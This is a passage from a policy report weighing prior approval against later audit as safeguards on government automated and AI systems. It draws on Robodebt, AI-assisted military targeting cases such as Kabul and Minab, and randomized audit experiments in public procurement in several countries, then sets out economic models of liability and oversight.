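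Self-assessment is still useful. An official who has to describe a method in writing may notice a problem, and an auditor can later compare the description with what the software did. Self-assessment also takes little enough work to apply to every system that affects people's rights, whereas an independent approver might have time only for the most serious ones. But its value depends on agencies doing the assessments and on someone else reading them.

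An auditor checking whether Canadian departments comply would need to compare the published assessments with a full list of the systems in use, because a department that ignores the directive publishes nothing. In the United States, a low number of waivers wouldn't show that agencies apply the safeguards, because officials can also avoid them by deciding that a system presumed to be high-impact isn't. Agencies must publish summaries of both the waivers and these decisions, so an auditor could check both. Without such checks, one can judge the rules only by their design.

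### What Australia has changed

The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted the royal commission's recommendations, some of them only in principle. On automation, the commission had asked the government to "consider" creating a common legal framework for automated services, with published algorithms and a clear route to review, and giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions. Agreeing to consider these changes commits the government to little, and neither recommendation would require independent approval before a system's launch.

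The changes to the other checks are more concrete. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Parliament also replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024 and has new powers to escalate cases that raise important questions. Holmes had also wanted to revive the Administrative Review Council, which studies how the whole system of reviewing government decisions works. The council's *Social Security Issues Paper* is an early result of its revival.

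These powers will help only if agencies take notice of the rulings. In 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies with many tribunal cases, including Services Australia, the successor to Human Services. None had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from the cases it lost. Agencies often sent the tribunal their documents but did not attend the hearing.

A newer dispute shows both the old habit and some improvement. It concerns people whose pay periods don't line up with their benefit fortnights, so officials must decide which fortnight the earnings belong to. In August 2024, a ruling by the old tribunal cast doubt on how Social Services recalculated such debts. That October, Social Services announced it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead.

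This time the question went to the courts. In July 2025, the Federal Court of Australia (2025) gave judgment on an appeal from the tribunal's ruling. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, then considered the same benefit rule in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the case of a casual grocery worker whose weekly pay periods did not line up with the benefit fortnight. It gave judgment in June 2026, less than two years after the tribunal's ruling.

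## Military strikes chosen with AI: when harm cannot be undone

Unlike an unlawful debt, which the Australian government could refund even years later, a mistaken air strike cannot be reversed. An investigation afterwards can help only the survivors and the people who might be hit next, so the approvals before a strike matter far more. Yet nearly all of those approvals take place inside the armed force that wants to carry out the strike.

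### The approvals before a strike

In a planned American strike, intelligence analysts nominate a target, such as a building, and explain its military value. Other analysts check the intelligence and compare the location with a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Specialists estimate how many civilians the chosen weapon would harm, and a military lawyer advises whether the attack would be lawful. A commander then decides whether to strike, usually a more senior one if the expected civilian harm is high.

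Any of these people can object, but they all serve in the same military, so their agreement is not prior authorization by an independent body. The specialists and the lawyer also depend on the analysts to identify the target correctly. If the analysts have recorded a school as a barracks, the specialists will estimate the harm from bombing a barracks, and the lawyer's advice will rest on the same mistake.

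Software now does much of the early work on a strike. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that it analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that it picked out the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes rather than hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A commander still decides, but has many more proposals to consider.

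### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians at a family home in Kabul. Seven were children, and CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in war, lists the youngest as two years old. There is no evidence that AI chose the target, so the case shows how approvals can fail without AI.

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The military expected another attack. Its drones followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. By the time the commander approved the strike, the strike team believed that the driver was working with Islamic State, that he had explosives in the car and that no civilians were close by. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, in fact worked for an American aid organisation,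 Nutrition and Education International.

The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and its most senior officer called it "righteous". Reporters from the *New York Times* then interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and obtained security camera footage from his office that showed him filling containers with water. A week after they published their findings, the military admitted its mistake. Documents that the newspaper later obtained through a lawsuit showed that military analysts had suspected within minutes of the strike that it had killed civilians.

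Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reviewed the strike first and reached largely the same conclusions as the later review. But Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wanted investigators from outside the strike planners' chain of command, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He chose Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, whose team interviewed 29 people and reviewed the intelligence the strike team had used.

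Said blamed poor communication, errors in carrying out the strike, and confirmation bias, meaning the team read ambiguous evidence as support for what it already believed. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but CBS News reports that nobody noticed at the time. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the material, while the strike team had hours.

He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. He called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He left discipline to commanders, and in December Austin accepted their recommendation to punish nobody. The Pentagon offered the families condolence payments and help with moving to the United States.

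The inquiry explained this strike well but examined little beyond it. The full report is classified. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises Said for repeatedly telling reporters not to draw conclusions about the wider drone programme from one "very unique" case. If a team can misread eight hours of video while looking for a bomber, other teams have probably made similar mistakes where no reporter investigated.

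### Gaza: twenty seconds for each target

In November 2023 the Israeli military described Gospel, a system that uses AI to recommend targets to its analysts. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported more serious allegations in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a second system, Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

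One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They also said the army had approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. At that rate, around 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly. Most of those would presumably have been men, so the check would not have caught them.

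The Israeli military denies this. It says it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine every target. The military's use of AI to help propose targets is established, but how carefully people checked those proposals is disputed. Six officers described a similar practice, which is significant evidence, but they were anonymous, and the approval records that could resolve the dispute are not public.

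If the reviews did take only 20 seconds each, time pressure does not fully explain why. Forty analysts could spend 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names in roughly eight weeks, or about 12,300 hours of work in total. An army at war may be unwilling to wait that long, but it would then be choosing speed over a proper check.

### Minab: what investigators found and what sources allege

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International found that the attack killed 156 people, more than 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

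The basic facts are well supported. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force. Satellite images described by Air Force Times show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk missile, which no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate. Several news organisations reported that a preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible and blamed outdated target records.

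In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a combined toll of at least 178 civilians for the two strikes. The mission concluded that US forces had meant to hit the school building and had not missed the base by accident, but this does not mean they knew it was a school. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

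The explanation for the error comes mostly from unnamed sources. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the people planning the strike missed the analyst's note because their systems were not connected. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders also bypassed warnings in targeting databases that intelligence on Iranian sites was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Both accounts could be true, because the note about this site could have been lost while the databases still displayed a general warning about old data.

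It is much less clear whether AI contributed. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven and reportedly helped suggest about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show that either system proposed the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had contributed. Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that AI was an unlikely cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, and Semafor's sources also blamed people.

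AI could still have made a human mistake more likely. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which soldiers and lawyers make judgments. A commander who expects 1,000 targets on the first day has a strong reason to dismiss a warning that would delay strikes on many of them.

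### What an investigation can still do

After a wrongful death, an investigation can lead to compensation, punishment, a corrected database or a safer procedure. The United States has a poor record on compensation and punishment. Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war. The payments offered after Kabul were therefore at the Pentagon's discretion. She thinks criminal law should require wilful wrongdoing, but that this requirement leaves accidents uncovered, so she proposes a separate compensation system.

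Others would hold the military responsible for more of these accidents. Lawfare points out that failing to keep a no-strike list up to date could itself break the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also rejects the idea that Minab was a blameless mistake. The argument is stronger if commanders ignored warnings, because then they knew about the risk.

Correcting records and procedures could save more lives, but only if the findings reach the people planning the next strike. Cohen's sources said that after Minab, Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while American strikes continued. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, but Congress had not received it by mid-July.

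The sources also said that nobody had ordered the usual in-depth review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An American official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Another possible reason for caution was that the agency's 2025 review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that the sites were "obliterated", and the agency's director later lost his job.

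The Pentagon had previously done more to protect civilians. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, it published a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it then hired about 166 people to carry it out. The plan called for closer study of civilians' whereabouts before an attack. There was good reason to focus on identification, since a study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Crootof adds that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they also succeeded more often. This is evidence against the idea that protecting civilians must weaken an army, though it does not prove that caution caused the success.

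The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but that figure leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026). The effect of the cuts is hard to measure because the administration also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

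Minab may have led to some improvements in targeting. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence. Software could be good at this, since it can compare old and new photographs of thousands of sites and flag changes such as a new wall. But it would not have helped at Minab if commanders had ignored its warnings too.

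### Should someone independent approve a strike first?

The case for prior authorization is strong because a death is irreversible. The threat of later punishment adds little protection when investigators usually find an honest mistake. In 2013, American senators discussed a special court to approve some drone strikes on suspected terrorists. Jeh Johnson, who had recently stepped down as the Pentagon's top lawyer, objected that judges would be issuing death warrants in secret after hearing only the government's side, and that the facts could change after they ruled. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court had opted for a check after the fact by requiring an independent investigation of each targeted killing.

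Another objection is that an approval adds little if it takes seconds and rests on the system's own evidence. People tend to trust a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing 290 people, after its combat system displayed the plane as a fighter. Crootof notes that the crew had data contradicting this. A judge shown only Maven's summary of a target could make the same mistake, just as judges approved MI5's warrants based on its false assurances.

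This is a good argument against hurried approvals, but not against all approvals. An approver with separate evidence could have stopped the Minab strike. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, while a comparison of old and new satellite images would have shown the wall and a separate entrance. The building had been there for years, so someone outside the targeting team could have checked it long before the war. Checking 1,000 targets for twenty minutes each would take 42 people one eight-hour day. Approvals could also expire after a set time, so that nobody could strike a building based on an old photograph.

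Strikes on moving targets are harder to review in advance, but the Kabul team watched Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. A second group would have had time to watch the same video and argue that he might be innocent. Said recommended a similar review within the military to counter confirmation bias. When a missile will land in thirty seconds, there is no time for an outsider to approve the response.

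Hudson's proposal falls between approval and audit. He wants a rule that the Pentagon must pause, undergo an independent audit and give a public account after grave civilian harm. It does not have to do any of these now. A pause could not have saved the children in Minab. But within a week, the military's own early reviews indicated that an American strike had hit the school, and there was already evidence that old intelligence was partly to blame. An independent supervisor with the power to stop strikes could then have made the military recheck its other old targets before attacking them.

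## Field experiments on approval and audit in public spending

None of the cases so far has a control group. FBI searches for Americans fell steeply after 2021, but several rules changed at about the same time, and no comparable group remained under the old ones. We also can't test how the Minab strike would have gone with an independent approver.

Economists have made such comparisons in public spending, where governments buy similar things thousands of times and have sometimes let researchers vary the checks. Their studies of Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Chile examined human officials, and none tested AI. The findings are still useful because people decide whether to use an AI system, how to set it up and what to do with its output, and those people may respond to checks much as other officials do.

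### Does the threat of an audit work?

In 2003 and 2004, an Indonesian government programme paid villages to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 of these villages.

Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts, and every study village in them learned before building began that auditors were certain to come. He assigned whole subdistricts because officials who heard that auditors were visiting the next village might have expected a visit too. The study had 283 villages that faced a certain audit and 325 that faced the usual small risk. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

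Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. They visited few of the other villages, and people often considered their agency corrupt, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows away, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much material disappears without theft.

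In villages certain to be audited, missing money fell from 27.7% of spending to 19.2%. The size of the fall is uncertain, since one analysis gives only 4.8 percentage points, which could be chance, but the estimates vary less when they include extras such as culverts and retaining walls. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections made after a visit. Each audit cost about $366, including the villagers' time, and reduced the missing money by about $468.

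Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when everyone knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which could not prove theft. An official who is certain to be audited may therefore still have little reason to fear punishment.

A Brazilian experiment suggests that an audit need not be certain to deter people. In 2009 the federal comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, chosen at random. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%, according to a summary in Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*

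Avis and his co-authors studied what happens after an audit. Brazil began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003, and by February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two examining accounts, construction projects and services. In the later lotteries, some of the chosen municipalities had been audited before and others had not. This difference was due to chance, so the researchers could compare the two groups fairly.

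The municipalities with an earlier audit had about 8% fewer irregularities that the auditors classed as corruption. They showed no clear fall in mismanagement, such as incomplete forms or badly stored food.

The comptroller's office sent its reports to prosecutors and the police, and an audit made later legal action about 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, while voters' ability to remove corrupt mayors explains much less. The 72% figure is less certain than the 8% figure, because it comes from a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave rather than from the lottery.

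News of audits also reduced corruption. In places with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5%. The researchers found no such effect in places without local media. This is a reason to publish audit findings about government AI where possible, so that officials elsewhere can learn from them.

Both countries' results support random audits as a way to deter officials from knowingly misusing an AI tool, for example by adding people to a facial recognition watchlist without a good reason. They give much less reason to expect audits to prevent unintended faults. The threat of an audit would not have changed Robodebt's arithmetic, though it might have made officials more nervous about launching the system. Audits can reduce unintended faults if someone uses the findings to redesign the software, as the FBI did with its default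 search setting, but these experiments did not test that.

Rock missing from a road is also easier to measure than an unjustified intrusion, because an engineer can dig up the road and check, while two honest judges may disagree about whether a search was proportionate.

### What does prior approval cost?

The most direct test comes from Punjab, Pakistan. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) studied about 600 officials who buy ordinary goods, such as paper and cleaning products, for government offices.

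A buyer chooses a supplier, receives the goods and then sends the paperwork to the Accountant General, an independent federal agency that must approve the payment before the government makes it. Its staff can keep asking for more documents. Because the buyer has already placed the order, this approval comes later than a warrant would.

The researchers randomly gave some buyers more authority for a year. These buyers received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of an average buyer's budget, to spend without the agency's approval. For their other purchases, the government issued a fixed list of the documents that the agency could demand. The experiment narrowed prior approval without abolishing it. The usual audit after the financial year still covered all purchases, including those made with the cash.

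Buyers with more authority paid about 9% less for the same goods, without buying worse products or changing how much they bought. Another group could earn bonuses for good value but had no extra authority. Their prices fell by about 3%, which could be chance.

The effect of the extra authority depended on how promptly approvers worked. Each of the 26 districts had its own Accountant General's office, and the researchers looked at how many purchases each office left until the last month of the financial year, when unspent budgets expire. An office that approves many payments late may be slow, or its staff may be holding out for bribes. Giving buyers more authority reduced prices by as much as 15% to 20% where many approvals came late, but had no effect where approvers were prompt. The researchers had not planned this comparison before the experiment began, so it calls for more caution than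 the overall 9% figure.

Suppliers may charge more when they expect to wait for payment, but that cannot explain the whole effect, because they would have had to charge interest of 242% a year. Buyers with more authority also spent more time on purchasing and cared less about finding suppliers who could offer credit or help get the agency's approval.

Bandiera and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. In it, a "good" official acts in the public interest, and a "bad" one is corrupt or lazy. The table shows the prices they use to illustrate the model, where 100 is the lowest price a supplier would accept.

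| | No approver | Good approver | Bad approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good buyer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad buyer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good approver restrains a bad buyer, but a bad approver raises the price even when the buyer is good. If half of the buyers are bad, the average price is 111.5 without approvers, 106.5 with good approvers and 136.5 with bad ones. In this example, approval saves money only if fewer than one approver in six is bad. The exact threshold depends on invented prices, but the model's general conclusion is that approval raises prices when approvers are only as good as the people they check, so they must be clearly better for it to save money.

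The researchers prefer checks after the purchase, partly because a buyer has less reason to bribe someone who cannot block it. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article for policymakers about the experiment, goes further and suggests that prior approval probably does more harm than good in many places. It recommends giving buyers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a government can relax prior approval and save money while keeping the later audit. It did not test what would happen without that audit. Extremely high prices did not become more common, which offers some reassurance to people who fear that giving buyers more freedom will cause occasional scandals.

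The most useful finding for government AI is that the harm done by requiring approval depends heavily on who gives it and how quickly. The Dutch TIB, which usually decides within a week, is likely to do less damage than an approver who lets requests pile up for months. But the comparison leaves out the main benefit of a warrant, which is that a judge can protect a person's privacy by refusing an unjustified hack. The Punjab experiment had no equivalent of that person, since the government simply lost some money when a buyer paid too much for paper. Its 9% is therefore evidence of the harm approval can do, but not of its benefits.

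### When checks push people the wrong way

In Indonesia, officials who expected an audit gave more work to relatives. About 30% of households overall had someone in a paid job on the road. Knowing that an audit was certain raised that share by 14 percentage points for relatives of the project's head and by 8 points for relatives of village officials. The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not the workers' family ties. Officials may have replaced theft with favours, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do a good job. Olken leans towards the first explanation but does not consider it proven.

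The risk of audits discouraging good practice is clearer in Chile. The government was encouraging public bodies to buy through open auctions, in which any qualified firm can compete, instead of awarding contracts directly to a firm of their choice. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that after an audit, bodies used auctions less and direct awards more.

In 2011 and 2012, Chile's comptroller gave public bodies a secret score for importance and was more likely to audit those above certain cutoffs. Their study compared bodies just above and just below these cutoffs, rather than assigning audits at random. The two groups should be very similar, and since none of the bodies knew the score existed, they could not arrange to fall on one side. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points.

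The bodies just above the cutoffs spent about 7 to 9 percentage points less of their money through auctions, and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts, than those just below. The effect of an audit itself must have been larger, since many bodies above the cutoffs were not audited and some below were, but the data are too limited to estimate how much larger.

More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials described as emergencies, a justification that is easy to abuse. Fewer firms competed, and more of the contracts went to firms that had sold to the same body before. There were also signs that prices rose.

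The reason is the comptroller's checklist, which contained 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions, but only four to seven for direct contracts. If an official makes one mistake in every 50 steps and the auditors apply every check, they will find about one fault in each auction and one in every ten direct contracts. An official who follows the government's advice to use auctions will therefore look about ten times as careless as one who uses direct contracts.

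Auditors do not apply every check in practice, so the researchers persuaded the comptroller to record what its auditors did when they examined 105 contracts in 2015. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many faults in the auctions. Legal penalties were fairly rare, but officials had other reasons to worry, such as damage to their careers and reputations. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% considered the overall consequences of a detected fault at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year.

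The gap between the two groups roughly halved in the following year. The audited bodies may have returned to auctions, or other bodies may have learned the same lesson from their own audits or from colleagues.

Rules for government AI could easily create the same incentive. Under the American memo M-25-21, for example, an agency has less to test and document if it uses a fixed formula instead of AI. A carefully documented model also gives an auditor more to criticise than an official's undocumented judgement. The Chilean study shows that officials in a well-run government can respond to a checklist by choosing the procedure with fewer checks, even when that procedure is worse. It does not show that agencies choose their software this way.

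As remedies, Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the same number of steps in each procedure, look harder at the reasons for using the shorter one, or audit the bodies that use it most. They also suggest reducing the penalties for minor mistakes in the longer procedure. An auditor of government AI could similarly inspect systems that agencies have classed as low-risk, much as the Justice Department checked FBI searches labelled as foreign.

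One check can also weaken another. In some of the Indonesian villages, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. On average, these measures had little effect on missing money. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and found a large effect in villages with no audit planned, but none in villages that expected one. They argue that a credible audit can discourage citizens from checking for themselves.

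The TIB suspected something similar when the Dutch civilian intelligence agency cut back its internal legal checks. The Indonesian result concerns villagers and auditors, so it does not show whether a judge would read a warrant less carefully because inspectors will examine it later. But a government that adds a second check should not assume that the combined benefit will equal the sum of the two.

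### How a government could test checks on AI

A welfare agency could run a similar trial with software that looks for overpaid benefits. It would randomly divide its offices into three groups. In the first, an independent reviewer would have to approve each debt letter before it went out. In the second, the letters would go out immediately, and auditors would later examine a random sample and order corrections. The third group would have both checks.

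Someone other than the approvers and auditors would need to measure the results, as Olken's engineers did. A separate team could take a random sample of cases from every office and use payslips to work out what each person owed. The agency could then compare how many wrong letters people received, how long corrections took and how much each check cost.

The trial should last long enough to show whether busy reviewers start approving letters without reading them. It should also count the cases that staff move out of the automated system, since recorded errors could fall just because the difficult ones went somewhere with fewer checks.

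No government should randomly remove safeguards from real air strikes as an experiment, because people could die. But an armed force could give approvers old target files, including some that later proved wrong, and vary how much time they have and whether they see independent evidence. This would measure how often approvers catch a school recorded as a military building, and how much longer a careful check takes, without putting anyone at risk.

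## When both checks are worth their cost

Trials like these would take years, and governments have to decide in the meantime which checks to pay for. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar choice between controlling dangerous activities with safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt and controlling them by making people pay for the harm they cause.

### Safety rules or lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety regulation with liability, the duty to pay damages afterwards. He named four things that decide which works better:

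- Who knows more about the risk. If a firm understands its own dangers better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the decision to the firm.
- Whether the firm could pay for all the harm. A firm with $1 million has no more to lose from a $100 million accident than from a $1 million one.
- Whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to bother.
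- What the system costs to run. Courts have work to do only after an accident, while a regulator has to check firms that never cause one.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave an example in which each firm might cause an accident costing between $10,000 and $100,000. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range, so it must set one standard for all of them. If regulation is used alone, the best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on precautions. That is the right amount for a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm, too much for one that would cause less, and too little for one that would cause more. The table shows the results when victims can also sue.

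| Firm's assets | Chance that a victim sues | Better method if used alone | Best required spending if both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both methods is better than using either alone. The fear of a lawsuit makes most firms spend more than the minimum, so the regulator can set a lower minimum that affects only the safest firms. In the last row, that fear is so weak that no firm spends more than the minimum, and adding liability achieves nothing.

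Secret surveillance resembles the last row. Its victims rarely sue, and any compensation comes from taxpayers rather than from the official who made the decision, so most of the protection has to come from prior approval. A welfare debt is more like the first row, since the person receives a letter and the government can return the money. But few people with a Robodebt reached the tribunal, so a right to complain does not guarantee that people will use it.

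An agency usually knows its own operation better than an outsider does, which counts against prior approval. The exception is a danger the outsider has seen elsewhere, such as the technical risks that the Dutch TIB knew about and the MIVD had left out of its request. Shavell covers this in a second version of his example, where only the regulator knows the size of a danger common to all firms. The best standard rises from $70 to $81 if the danger is worse than the firms expect, but they need no standard if it does not exist, because they are already careful enough.

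Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to use both methods, even when every victim sues and every firm can pay. They studied negligence, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, so the firm has to guess what the court will decide. According to an earlier version of the article (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), a firm that is very unsure of the legal standard takes too little care, because extra precautions may not save it from paying. A firm that is nearly sure of the standard takes too much, because a little extra care almost guarantees that it will not pay.

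A minimum standard set in advance always makes the firm more careful, so it helps in the first situation and makes the second worse. When it helps, the best minimum is lower than the ideal level of care, because the risk of a lawsuit leads the firm to take some additional care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) called the 1990 article's result a conjecture and set out to complete the argument in their comment, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*.

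If officials respond as these firms do, prior approval is most useful while an AI tool is new and nobody knows what a court would consider proportionate. It becomes less useful once the rules are clear and officials fear breaking them. Some FBI staff may already have been avoiding legitimate searches for fear of "FISA jail", and another layer of approval could have made that worse.

These models mostly assume that money can make up for the harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* looks at harms that money can't fully make up for, such as death or serious injury. It finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient for these harms and that the best policy may combine the two methods.

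### Patrols and alarms

A government that chooses to check afterwards still has to decide who will look for problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress can oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In a "fire alarm" system, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to challenge an agency's decisions, and steps in when they complain.

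They argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that harmed nobody and can still miss the ones that did. With alarms, complainants do much of the searching at their own expense. The terms are still in use, and the Congressional Research Service's (2026) oversight manual for Congress has a section on them.

Complaints work as a check only if somebody notices the harm, knows where to complain and thinks it worth the trouble. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about covert surveillance, which most of the people affected cannot detect. That secrecy is the best reason to pay for inspections by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which don't depend on anyone complaining. Where people do notice the harm, as with a wrongful police stop, oversight can rely more on complaints, and inspectors can concentrate on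 patterns that no single complainant would see.

### A model of the two checks

In a simple model that combines these ideas, an agency already audits actions after the fact and is considering whether to also review each one beforehand. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an action is harmful | 1% | 1% |
| L | Loss from a harmful action | £100,000 | £1 million |
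| δ | Share of harmful actions that the audit deters | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| s | Share of actions that auditors examine | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that they detect the harm in an action they examine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r | Share of the loss they can then recover | 0.5 | 0 |
| a | Share of harmful actions that prior review stops | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first example, the average loss with no checks is 1% of £100,000, or £1,000 per action. The audit deters 30% of the harmful actions, which reduces the loss to £700. Auditors examine a tenth of the remaining actions, detect half of the harm in them and recover half of the loss from the harm they detect. This recovers 2.5% of the £700, leaving £682.50. Prior review would prevent 40% of that loss, so it is worth about £273 per action.

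Prior review also has a cost, c, for the reviewer's work, and another, d, for the delay. Adding it pays when:

a(1 − δ)pL(1 − sqr) > c + d

The second example is closer to a case in which someone dies or an informant is exposed. The loss is ten times as large and nobody can recover any of it. Prior review is then worth £2,800 per action.

The result depends heavily on a, the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop. If reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it and stop only one harmful action in twenty, prior review in the first example is worth £34. The deterrence figure may overstate the effect of audit. It is close to the effect Olken found in Indonesia, where villages knew they would be audited, whereas auditors here examine only one action in ten. If audit deters only 10% of harmful actions, prior review is worth £351.

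Delay can easily cost more than the review itself. If each day's wait costs the agency £50, a week's wait costs £350, which exceeds the £273 benefit. The same pattern appeared with real purchases in the Pakistani experiment, where approval did the most damage in districts with slow approvers.

The formula leaves out the loss when reviewers wrongly refuse good actions. Suppose they block 1% of harmless actions, each worth £10,000 to the public. That costs about £99 per action reviewed and reduces the benefit of review from £273 to £174. A right of appeal, like the one the Dutch defence minister used, can correct some of these refusals but adds its own costs.

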